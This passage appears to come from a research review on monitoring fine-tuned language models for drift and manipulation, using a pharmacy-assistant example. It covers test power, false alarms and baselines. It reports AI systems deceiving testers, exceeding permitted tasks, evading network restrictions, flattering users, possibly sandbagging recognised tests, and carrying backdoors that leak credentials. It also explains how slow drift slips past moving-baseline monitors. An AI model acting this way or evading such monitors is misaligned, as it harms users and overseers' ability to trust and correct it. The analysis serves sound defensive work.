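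Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes monitoring in general as a statistic with an alarm level chosen to control false alarms under a reference regime. She argues that when the regime changes, the operator may need to suspend the old calibration and rebuild it. Operators know in advance that a fine-tune will change the regime, so there is little excuse for keeping the old calibration.

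### How many prompts a threshold needs

A threshold that controls false alarms can still miss most real changes if the sample is too small. The chance of detecting a real change of a given size is the test's power. To compare failure rates p and p′, each sample needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

prompts. Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For a rise in failures from 1% to 2%,

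n = 2.8² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The pharmacy must therefore grade about 2,300 answers from each version, old and new, and it will still miss one in five such doublings. Raising the power to 95% takes about 3,800 answers from each.

| Change in failure rate | Prompts per sample at 80% power |
|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 370 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

The required sample grows about tenfold when failures become ten times rarer, so random traffic is poorly suited to detecting rare failures such as helping users forge prescriptions. Prompts chosen to provoke the failure raise its rate both before and after fine-tuning, which reduces the number of answers needed. A large stored baseline also reduces the number of new answers needed. If the 1% failure rate before fine-tuning is practically certain, about 980 new answers are enough to detect a rise to 2%.

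### Many metrics and rare attacks

The 5% level applies to one test. Suppose the pharmacy tracks 20 independent metrics, such as refusals, answer length and wrong dosages, and tests each at 5%. The chance that an unchanged model sets off at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Running these tests every week would produce about 52 false alarms a year. Real metrics overlap; for example, a refusal is usually also a short answer. False alarms therefore come in clusters, which usually makes the 64% too high but doesn't change the average number of false alarms.

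The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each metric is then tested at 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm in a round stays below 5% even if the metrics are related. But detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in one metric with 80% power now takes about 4,400 prompts per sample instead of 2,300. That is a reason to test only a few important behaviours strictly and treat the rest as background information. For tests with a tolerance, Richter and colleagues leave open how to choose a single ε for several behaviours.

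Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if the target is rare. Let π be the share of fine-tuning jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The probability that an alarm is right is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The auditing agent's main result was d = 56.2% and f = 1%. In 10,000 jobs, this gives:

| Malicious jobs | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
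|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 in 100) | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 10 (1 in 1,000) | 6 | 100 | 5% |

If π is 1 in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06% for half the alarms to be right, which is far lower than 100 benign audits can establish. Nobody has published a good estimate of π, so a provider can't yet tell which row applies.

Accidental damage may be far more common than attacks. If one job in five left a model seriously less safe, and a monitor detected this damage at the same rates, 93% of its alarms would be correct. A provider should therefore say what an alarm is meant to detect before reporting how reliable it is.

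### What each error costs

An alarm that is right 5% of the time may still be worth having. Let p be the probability that a change is harmful, given its score. Acting on the alarm makes sense when the expected cost of ignoring it is higher, or

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a full set of safety tests costs the pharmacy $500 and leaving a damaged model in service costs $50,000. Running the tests is worthwhile once p, the chance that the alarm is right, exceeds about 1%. Withdrawing the assistant, which costs $20,000 in lost business, is worthwhile only once p exceeds about 29%. An alarm with a 5% chance of being right therefore justifies the tests but not the withdrawal.

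Much of the dispute over strict and loose thresholds can be resolved by specifying what happens after an alarm. A regulator that has certified a model can use a strict threshold if an alarm only leads to questions for the provider. Even a small undeclared change deserves investigation, since no planned update explains it. A developer whose alarms block releases has reason to set a tolerance, because every false alarm holds up a release. The false alarm probabilities that researchers allow vary accordingly. Richter and colleagues used 5%, Zhang and colleagues 15% or 25%, and the glide tutorial 30%.

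The software company SAS lists three ways to choose the settings of a CUSUM: by costs, by the average number of checks before an alarm, or by the probability of error. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM on clinical risk models in 48 runs with thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations, and no threshold detected the drift in every run. In one group of patients the highest threshold produced no false alarms, but the paper warns that it also delays detection, so a degraded model goes on scoring patients for longer. The paper recommends no default threshold and advises hospitals to fix a false alarm rate in advance and calibrate on their own population.

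False alarms also make people less likely to act on real ones. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, engineers said that too many false alarms caused fatigue and led people to silence alerts. One described an internal tool that might show that an alert had fired about 1,000 times and that staff had ignored it 45% of the time. If staff also ignored 45% of real alarms, a monitor that detected 80% of problems would lead them to act on only 44%. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that practitioners find thresholds especially hard to set for specialised applications, and that this causes fatigue. For the most advanced AI models, *Deployment Corrections* (2023) warns that an automatic system with a low threshold could withdraw a model unnecessarily.

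The largest alert counts come from cloud computing rather than language models. According to *AlertGuardian* (2026), one gaming platform had more than 10,000 alert rules that generated 300,000 alerts a day. A filter removed 95% of them, which still left about ten a minute. Direct evidence on thresholds for deployed language models is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. The lack of evaluation was particularly marked for generative AI, where most sources are informal, including vendors' claims.

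Using two tests in sequence makes the threshold easier to choose. The first test needs little compute, has a low threshold and runs often. Its alarms trigger a second test, which needs more compute, before anyone withdraws a model. Suppose the first test detects 90% of harmful fine-tunes with 5% false positives, and the second detects 90% with 1%. If their errors are independent, the two together detect 81% with 0.05% false positives. With one harmful job in 1,000, about 62% of the final alarms are correct, and only about 51 of 1,000 jobs need the second test.

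The errors may not be independent, because a harmless but unusual fine-tune can confuse both tests. The second test should therefore measure something different. If the alarm was based on log probabilities, for example, the second test could measure how often the model complies with harmful requests. Repeating the same measurement protects only against passing noise. *Merlion* (2021), which describes a software library for time series, calls this kind of check commonplace in production. Its example alerts a person only after two high scores within an hour. But a fine-tune shifts every later score, so a repeat would usually confirm that the outputs had changed without showing that they had become harmful.

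### Resetting the baseline

After accepting each update, an operator has to decide whether to keep the original model as the baseline or replace it with the updated one. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated this choice with five language-model agents that learned from one another. Their charts raised an alarm when a summary of the agents' answers fell outside μ ± kσ. Ordinary learning set off repeated alarms when the baseline was fixed, but those alarms mostly stopped when the baseline was taken from the previous 200 steps.

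However, the moving baseline could miss slow changes. In some runs, one agent gradually began to give sabotaged answers, up to 75% of the time. The chart easily detected this change when it took ten steps, but when it took 800, the limits moved with the behaviour, and the summary stayed mostly within them while the other agents' accuracy declined. Helm and colleagues prove that a sufficiently slow agent can evade their moving baseline, and conjecture that the same trade-off applies to every monitor. The experiments simulate a group of agents, but the problem also applies to a series of fine-tunes.

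Let P₀ be the original distribution of scores and P₁, P₂, … the distributions after successive updates. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the one Richter and colleagues use,

D(P₀, Pₖ) ≤ D(P₀, P₁) + D(P₁, P₂) + … + D(Pₖ₋₁, Pₖ) ≤ kε

where k is now the number of updates and each one stays within the tolerance ε. If all the changes go in the same direction, the total can reach kε. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the pharmacy's failure rate could rise from 2% to 12% over ten updates without ever breaking the rule.

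Setting ε to zero doesn't fully prevent this, because every test misses small changes. Suppose five updates raise the failure rate from 1% to 2% in steps of 0.2 percentage points, and the pharmacy compares each version with the previous one on fresh samples of 2,300 prompts. Each comparison has at most about a 10% chance of raising an alarm, so all five updates have about a 60% chance of passing. Comparing the last version with the original on samples of the same size would detect the rise 80% of the time.

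The pharmacy should therefore keep the original baseline, including its prompts, answers and judge, even if it also compares each release with the last. Comparing with the previous version helps identify which update caused a jump, while comparing with the original limits the total drift. The original baseline will become outdated for behaviour the company meant to change, such as the wording of delivery answers. Resetting it for that behaviour is reasonable if someone approves and records the change. No update was supposed to make the assistant more willing to help with forged prescriptions, so the baseline for that behaviour should not change.

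## Whether passing tests show that nothing has drifted

Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes its model, compares it with the original baseline and gets no alarm. People who monitor only chosen behaviours would normally release the model. Others, who want to monitor the outputs as a whole or the model's internal state, would object that the tests may have missed the change. Kaplan tested this objection in his October 2026 preprint by damaging models to known degrees and comparing what different measurements detected.

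### Known doses of harmful training

Kaplan used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it replies, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which replies directly. He fine-tuned both with LoRA on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In one training set every answer was correct. In the others he replaced between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful answers to the same questions. The number of examples and the training recipe stayed the same, so the model trained only on correct answers is a matched benign control for the rest.

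He then tested each model with three sets of prompts. The self-interest set tests whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need, and the oversight set tests whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets has 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts. The last set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Every model answered every prompt twice, and a larger Llama model classified the answers as aligned or not. Drift is the difference between the model's share of aligned answers and the control's, measured prompt by prompt. Six wordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan counted questions rather than prompts when he calculated the uncertainty.

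The two rounds of answers served as a null test. On self-interest, two rounds from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of 40 cases, as chance would predict. For each comparison Kaplan also calculated the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. Some of the values, in percentage points:

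| Version of the model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, harmful examples in the prompt | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning on, trained on 75% harmful answers | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, trained on correct answers | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama, trained on correct answers | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The test is most sensitive where the answers vary least. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts, so the test can detect a drop of about 3 points. The test is much weaker on the harmful requests because there are only 35 of them. Its minimum detectable drift there is 23.3 points, so if a fine-tune raised harmful compliance by 20 points, the test would miss it about a third of the time. Lowering that minimum to 5 points would take about 760 questions.

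Many published results are less precise than this. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. In his data, the similarity between wordings of the same question multiplied the variance by up to three, which would raise the requirement to as many as about 12,000. He also notes that the original evaluation of emergent misalignment used only eight questions. Sampling those questions more often doesn't show how the model would answer different ones.

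### Drift that reasoning hid

The main results compare each version with the control. The first three columns of figures show self-interest drift in percentage points. The last column shows how far Qwen's activations moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift after fully harmful training. Kaplan measured the activations with reasoning off, using the published code for trait-space monitoring.

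| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

Qwen fine-tuned on 75% harmful data passed the test with reasoning on. The drop of 1.2 points was well within the noise, and a second judge model's grades, on a scale from 1 to 7, showed no change either. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a share of aligned answers 30.4 points below the control's. On 240 new medical questions, this version gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

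The gap is large, but its exact size is less certain. Kaplan measured the same version without reasoning in two later experiments and found drifts of 20.9 and 22.9 points. His readings of the unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and the figures with reasoning on compare models that ran on different servers. Both variations are too small to explain the difference between a drop of at least 20 points and one of 1.2.

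A little reasoning hid most of the drift in the 75% version. When Kaplan let it reason for at most 256 tokens, its drift fell from 20.9 points to 4.7, although he usually had to cut the reasoning off before it was finished. After fully harmful training, reasoning under the same limit roughly halved the drift, from 39.8 points to 20.4.

He then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one stock sentence repeated. For the 75% version, drift was 22.9 points with nothing before the answer, about 15 with either filler and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning. Filler therefore removed a little under half as much drift as reasoning did. However, the evidence that filler has any effect is weak, because its difference from no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

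Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have changed mainly how Qwen answers directly. Filler would then help a little because it puts the model partly back into its reasoning mode. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test this. Alternatively, reasoning may give the original safety training another chance to influence the answer, which fits the larger effect of real reasoning. Reasoning also moved every version closer to 100% aligned, which left less room for differences, but this can't explain a gap of 20 or 30 points. The model doesn't seem to have reasoned its way to a harmful position and then hidden it, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies.

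### What the scores left out

An overall score would have missed much of this. In a preliminary run on seven dispositions, fully harmful training lowered Qwen's combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16. Kaplan chose those two dispositions for the main study because of these results, and wrote new questions for them so that a chance result on the original questions would not carry over.

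The choice of baseline can also hide damage. Training the control on correct medical advice made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, lowering its refusal rate by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Comparing the harmful fine-tune with the control subtracts this drop, which is right for measuring the effect of the harmful answers. But the pharmacy's customers would use a model with the full drop, so the pharmacy also needs to compare the new model with the unmodified one before release.

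The score also left out prompts that the model didn't answer. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each prompt, as if the unmodified Qwen had given those answers itself. Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its score with correct exchanges. But it left 55 of 790 prompts unanswered because it reasoned until it reached the token limit, compared with none after correct exchanges. A monitor that grades only finished answers would find no drift, even though a customer would get no reply to about one question in 14.

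The study has one author and hasn't yet been peer reviewed. It covers two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, LoRA training, two topics (the other being financial advice) and questions in a chat format. Most doses were tested with a single training run. Kaplan reports that Chua and colleagues (2025) found misaligned answers with reasoning on in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after fully harmful training, which agrees with his own result at 100%. Nobody has yet tested whether reasoning hides the effects of smaller doses in larger models. The finding is still a clear counterexample, which is enough to reject the general claim that a model that passes its tests hasn't drifted, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

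### The GPT-4o update

Kaplan's tests covered the right behaviour, but in the wrong setting. When OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update in April 2025, it did not check for the behaviour that changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had passed most of its checks. The offline tests, which run stored prompts before release, generally looked good, including the tests of behaviour. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.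 The company chose to rely on the favourable test results rather than the testers' impressions.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour more agreeable answers. The A/B test also used those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on these measures, so a larger trial would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI also reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually and that the problem may have come from their combination, in which case testing each change alone would also have missed it.

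The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Live use revealed within days a problem that the tests had missed, but many people were exposed to it in the meantime. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

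OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs. Only the second change helps with faults that nobody has identified yet, and it depends on staff being willing to delay a release because of an impression they can't quantify.

### Claude's serving faults

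Outputs can also get worse while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three overlapping faults from that summer. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers the company had set up for much longer inputs. In late August, a configuration error occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Around the same time, new code exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration. This bug depended on batch size and unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

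Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades the final result may miss it. The evaluations were also noisy, and staff had no clear way to connect the growing number of complaints with a particular change. Anthropic's privacy rules made the investigation harder because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback.

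The small share of affected traffic must have made the fault harder to detect. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If such a request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail and the usual failure rate is 2%, the overall rate rises to 2.16%. Detecting that increase with 80% power takes about 125,000 graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. At that level, the overall failure rate would be 5.2%, and about 530 answers from each period would be enough.

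Some users had a much worse experience than the average. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. A monitor that checked for several failures in a row within a user or session would probably have detected the fault sooner than one that averaged over all requests.

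Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. A fixed prompt set can reveal a routing fault only if its prompts take the same route as customers' requests, so tests replayed on a separate test server would have kept passing throughout August.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests sometimes find a problem before release. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*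 adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

This is a case of drift because the model's behaviour changed from the previous version. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to stopping early. A score that combined ability with staying in scope might have shown an improvement. OpenAI had tested the two separately, and its staff were willing to hold back a more capable model because it had become worse at staying in scope.

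OpenAI also knew by then what to look for, because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company then wrote a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in none. It is not clear whether this test was one of the two on which GPT-6.1 did worse.

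GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test also did not prove that the model had stopped exceeding its permissions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. Both results concern models that exceed their permissions, but they rank the two models in opposite order, which may be due to differences in the tasks and conditions.

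### One name, two months apart

A passing result also goes out of date, and nobody knows in advance when. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. A second model played the user in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

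The researchers ran their tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from the same scenarios in mid-August. In August, the model behind the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed. The API version of GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates. A change in the scenarios or the grading should have affected both models, so it is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

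Kirgis and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that such changes make attention to safety testing "practically for naught". Developers can expect updates to a model whose name ends in "latest", and this update made the model safer. But an auditor's verdict from August would no longer have applied in October, so auditors need to date their results and repeat their tests.

The study also found that API tests can misrepresent how a model behaves in the product. OpenAI offers these API models so that developers can evaluate the models in ChatGPT. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less and in the opposite direction, with somewhat better results through the API than in the app. Using one model's results to correct the other's would therefore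 have made the estimate less accurate.

In the chat interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often on average over a whole conversation, but at different points. GPT-4o suggested it most around the fourth turn and less as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 suggested it increasingly towards the end. A test with single questions could not show this. These differences in timing are less certain than the reversal between August and October, because there were only 56 conversations in all and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours).

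### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Models can often recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would with real users. This can happen without any deliberate strategy, because safety training often uses prompts that resemble safety tests, and a model may have learned its best behaviour for that kind of prompt. Kaplan describes an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a misaligned model more safety training on chat prompts. Its answers in chat tests then looked aligned, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

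Kaplan checked whether recognizing a test affected the models' answers in his own study. Two judge models rated how likely his prompts were to come from a test, and the average was 6 out of 7. Among the self-interest questions, answers to those that looked more like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the prompts looked like tests, so it is little evidence of how the models would answer prompts that don't. Qwen's reasoning mentioned testing most often when the conversation contained 100 harmful exchanges. It did so on 75% of prompts in that condition, and its aligned rate did not change.

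A model that hid its behaviour on purpose would be a harder problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted by the news site Transformer, acknowledges that the company would probably be unable to catch the model if it covertly underperformed on tests. This isn't evidence that the model does so, but it means that a good score alone can't rule it out.

More realistic prompts reduce the problem, because tasks from real work are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. The system card includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour from a simulation that uses OpenAI's internal traffic for Codex, its programming assistant. The simulation covers more than 54,000 tasks, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* cites it to support the claim that GPT-6 Astra stays within its permissions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But these tasks come from OpenAI's own staff, and customers may ask for other things.

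### What each kind of monitoring can miss

Fixed prompts gave the clearest measurements in these cases, but also the most misleading reassurance. The easiest improvement for the pharmacy is to replay its prompts through the production system under every setting that customers might encounter, including with reasoning off. A pass should then be reported with the size of change it rules out, because "no drift detected" could leave room for a change of 3 points or of 20. Kaplan's 75% result, for example, rules out a self-interest drift of more than about 3 points with reasoning on, apart from variation between servers, but does not cover reasoning off.

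Providers don't always publish enough for outsiders to judge how much an unchanged test score shows. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy point out that OpenAI's account of its internal hallucination test doesn't say how many items the test has. Without that number, readers can't tell whether an unchanged score comes from 50 questions or 50,000.

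The GPT-4o and Claude problems were discovered in live use, after the tests had passed. But live use reveals a problem only after people have received bad answers, and only if someone recognises them as bad. Customers are more likely to complain about broken code than about flattery or a dosage that is wrong but plausible. Monitoring the model's actions instead of users' reactions can be quicker. In a separate incident on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, though the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

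Internal readings showed a large shift in Kaplan's 75% version, although his main test with reasoning on had found no drift and a later test with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens found only about 4 points. He took the readings from the prompt alone, before any reasoning, so they reflect what the model learned in training and don't predict what it will say after reasoning. Such readings would probably have missed the Claude faults, at least if engineers had taken them from a sound copy of the weights on a separate machine. The readings also shift after harmless changes. Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful answers, although the correct advice did not make the model's answers more self-interested. On some traits, readings from two training runs that differed only in their random seed could differ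 by about 20% of the full shift.

If the pharmacy's internal readings change while its tests still pass, it should therefore compare the readings with those of a matched benign control and repeat the tests with reasoning off. An API customer can't take internal readings but can often repeat the tests with reasoning off. In Kaplan's experiment, that alone would have revealed most of what the internal readings showed.

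## Whether drift can tell manipulation from harmless change

Once the pharmacy has found a real change in its model, it has to decide how to respond. After an accident, it can retrain the model on better data. After an attack, it also needs to find out who was responsible and what else they altered. The response therefore depends on whether anyone intended the change as well as on whether it does harm:

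| Kind of change | Intended? | Harmful? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended specialisation | Yes | No | Delivery answers become more accurate |
| Harmless side effect | No | No | Dosage answers become shorter but stay correct |
| Harmful accident | No | Yes | Training on delivery answers weakens refusals of forgery requests |
| Deliberate manipulation | Yes, but not by the pharmacy | Yes | A contractor adds training examples that help forgers |

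Some researchers monitor the model's internal state and hope that manipulation changes that state in ways that harmless training doesn't. Others examine the fine-tuning job and doubt that drift alone can establish the purpose of the fine-tuning.

A drift score depends only on the old and new models and on how the monitor compares them. If an accident and an attack produced exactly the same new model, every such score would be the same. In practice they will usually produce different models, so a score S can still shift the odds. By Bayes' rule,

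P(attack | S) / P(other cause | S) = [P(S | attack) / P(S | other cause)] × [P(attack) / P(other cause)]

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio. If attacks produce such a score ten times as often as other causes do, the score multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. The odds stay the same if attacks and other causes produce it equally often, however large the drift is. To estimate this ratio, researchers have to measure drift in both harmless and manipulated models.

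### Shared routes

Someone can manipulate a model's behaviour through its training data, its users' feedback, its weights or its system prompt, and operators make ordinary changes through the same routes. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulated feedback and tampered model updates among the attacks on applications built on language models, but it also lists feedback loops, online updates and altered configurations as causes of ordinary drift. Tracing a change to users' feedback therefore doesn't show manipulation. Ordinary thumbs-up ratings may have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025, and a group of fake accounts could push a model in the same direction.

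The paper recommends different records for each route. For feedback, an operator would log who sent it and when. For model updates, the operator would log the submitter's identity and a cryptographic signature that shows whether anyone has altered the file. For settings, the operator would log who had privileged access and what they changed. This is a position paper without experiments, so it gives no figures for how often such records expose an attack.

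*AI Data Security* (IC3, 2025), joint government guidance hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, covers the risks that arise from development onwards when the data behind an AI system lose their integrity. According to the version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), AI data security depends on basic cybersecurity protection for every dataset involved. The pharmacy would need that protection whether or not its outputs had drifted.

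### How far the weights moved

The best evidence that drift can help tell manipulation from harmless change comes from an experiment with a matched benign control. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to work as software agents with a hidden behaviour. On at least 99.6% of requests with a particular cue, the agents sent the user's credentials to an outsider as well as doing the requested task. The control models were trained with the same recipe and the same ordinary conversations, but none of the malicious examples.

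The researchers then measured how much each model differed from its original. For the weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for each weight matrix and took the largest value. For the activations, they used 500 prompts without the cue and calculated a divergence using the activations' averages and spreads.

| Measure | Model | Benign control | Poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
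| Weights | 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Weights | 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |
| Activations | 4B | 5,877 | 6,136 | 1.04 |
| Activations | 8B | 7,521 | 9,021 | 1.20 |

Distance from the original model cannot distinguish manipulation from harmless change without the control. The harmless 8B model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so any single threshold that caught both poisoned models would also flag the harmless 8B model. The poisoned 4B model's activations barely differed from the control's, which is unsurprising because none of the prompts contained the cue.

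Part of the gap in the weights comes from longer training. The poisoned models trained on about twice as much data as the controls, for 398 steps instead of 200. When Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models after nearly the same number of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. Most of the difference remained for the 4B model, but only slightly more than half remained for the 8B model.

In the shorter comparison, the 8B model's weight ratio also falls below 1.3, the alarm level the researchers suggest. They reply that the model's activation ratio of 1.20 would still trigger an alarm, because the alarm level for activations is 1.15. But that 1.20 comes from the full-length runs, so longer training may have raised it too.

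The study had only one control for each model size, so how much the ratio would vary between harmless runs is unknown. If poisoning had no effect, the poisoned model would still move further than a single control half the time. A ratio of 2.20 is hard to attribute to chance, but 1.25 could be ordinary variation. The researchers also measured two versions of each poisoned model after further training and got nearly identical results, but those versions started from the same poisoned weights, so they add little independent evidence. The researchers describe their alarm levels as point estimates for one recipe.

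The comparison also may not isolate manipulation, because the poisoned models learned an additional behaviour and the controls learned none. Training the pharmacy's assistant to add a harmless reminder about flu vaccines in winter might move the weights just as far. A control that learned a harmless action in response to the same cue would test this. Until someone runs that test, the extra movement is evidence that a training set contained more than the control's, and only indirectly evidence of malice. Nghiem and colleagues' careful sports stories also caused a lot of drift, which is a reason for caution.

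The audit could still help a website that distributes models. If a publisher declares the training data and recipe, the website can repeat the training and investigate a model that has drifted much further than expected. But the publisher may misstate the recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how large a mismatch the method can tolerate.

### Drift in the answers

API customers can't inspect a model's weights, so they would need to find signs of manipulation in its output. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) built a detector that does this in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answers with a fixed hostile phrase whenever its prompt contains a certain cue.

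The detector combines two checks. The first converts each answer into an embedding e and compares it with c, the average embedding of answers given without the cue:

d = 1 − cos(e, c)

d is 0 when an answer's embedding points in the same direction as the average embedding, because the cosine is then 1. The other check adds two simple questions with known answers, called canary questions, to each prompt. One asks for the capital of France. If the answer is unlike the stored ones, the detector raises an alarm.

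The researchers collected 40 answers to five prompts, half with the cue and half without. The embedding check detected 70% of the hostile answers, and the canary questions detected 75%. Together they detected 17 of 20 (85%) and raised no false alarms on the 20 ordinary answers, for an overall accuracy of 92.5%.

These results are much weaker than they look from the percentages. With no false alarms in 20 answers, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 14%. The paper describes no separate data for choosing the thresholds, so it seems they were chosen and tested on the same answers. Some of the figures also conflict. The hostile answers had an average d of 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so a threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them, not 70%.

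The test was also unusually easy. Every answer with the cue contained the hostile phrase and none of the others did, so a simple text search would have detected all 20. More importantly, Zanbaghi and colleagues did not test a harmless fine-tune. If the pharmacy trained its model to answer in a new format, the embeddings might also move away from the old average, and the detector could raise an alarm for a change the company wanted.

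*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, the study of language models that answer questions as a group, provides better evidence that drift rises with the amount of manipulation. In its simulation, two of the three models turn hostile partway through a labelled sample. The score compares each model's pattern of errors with an earlier, clean sample:

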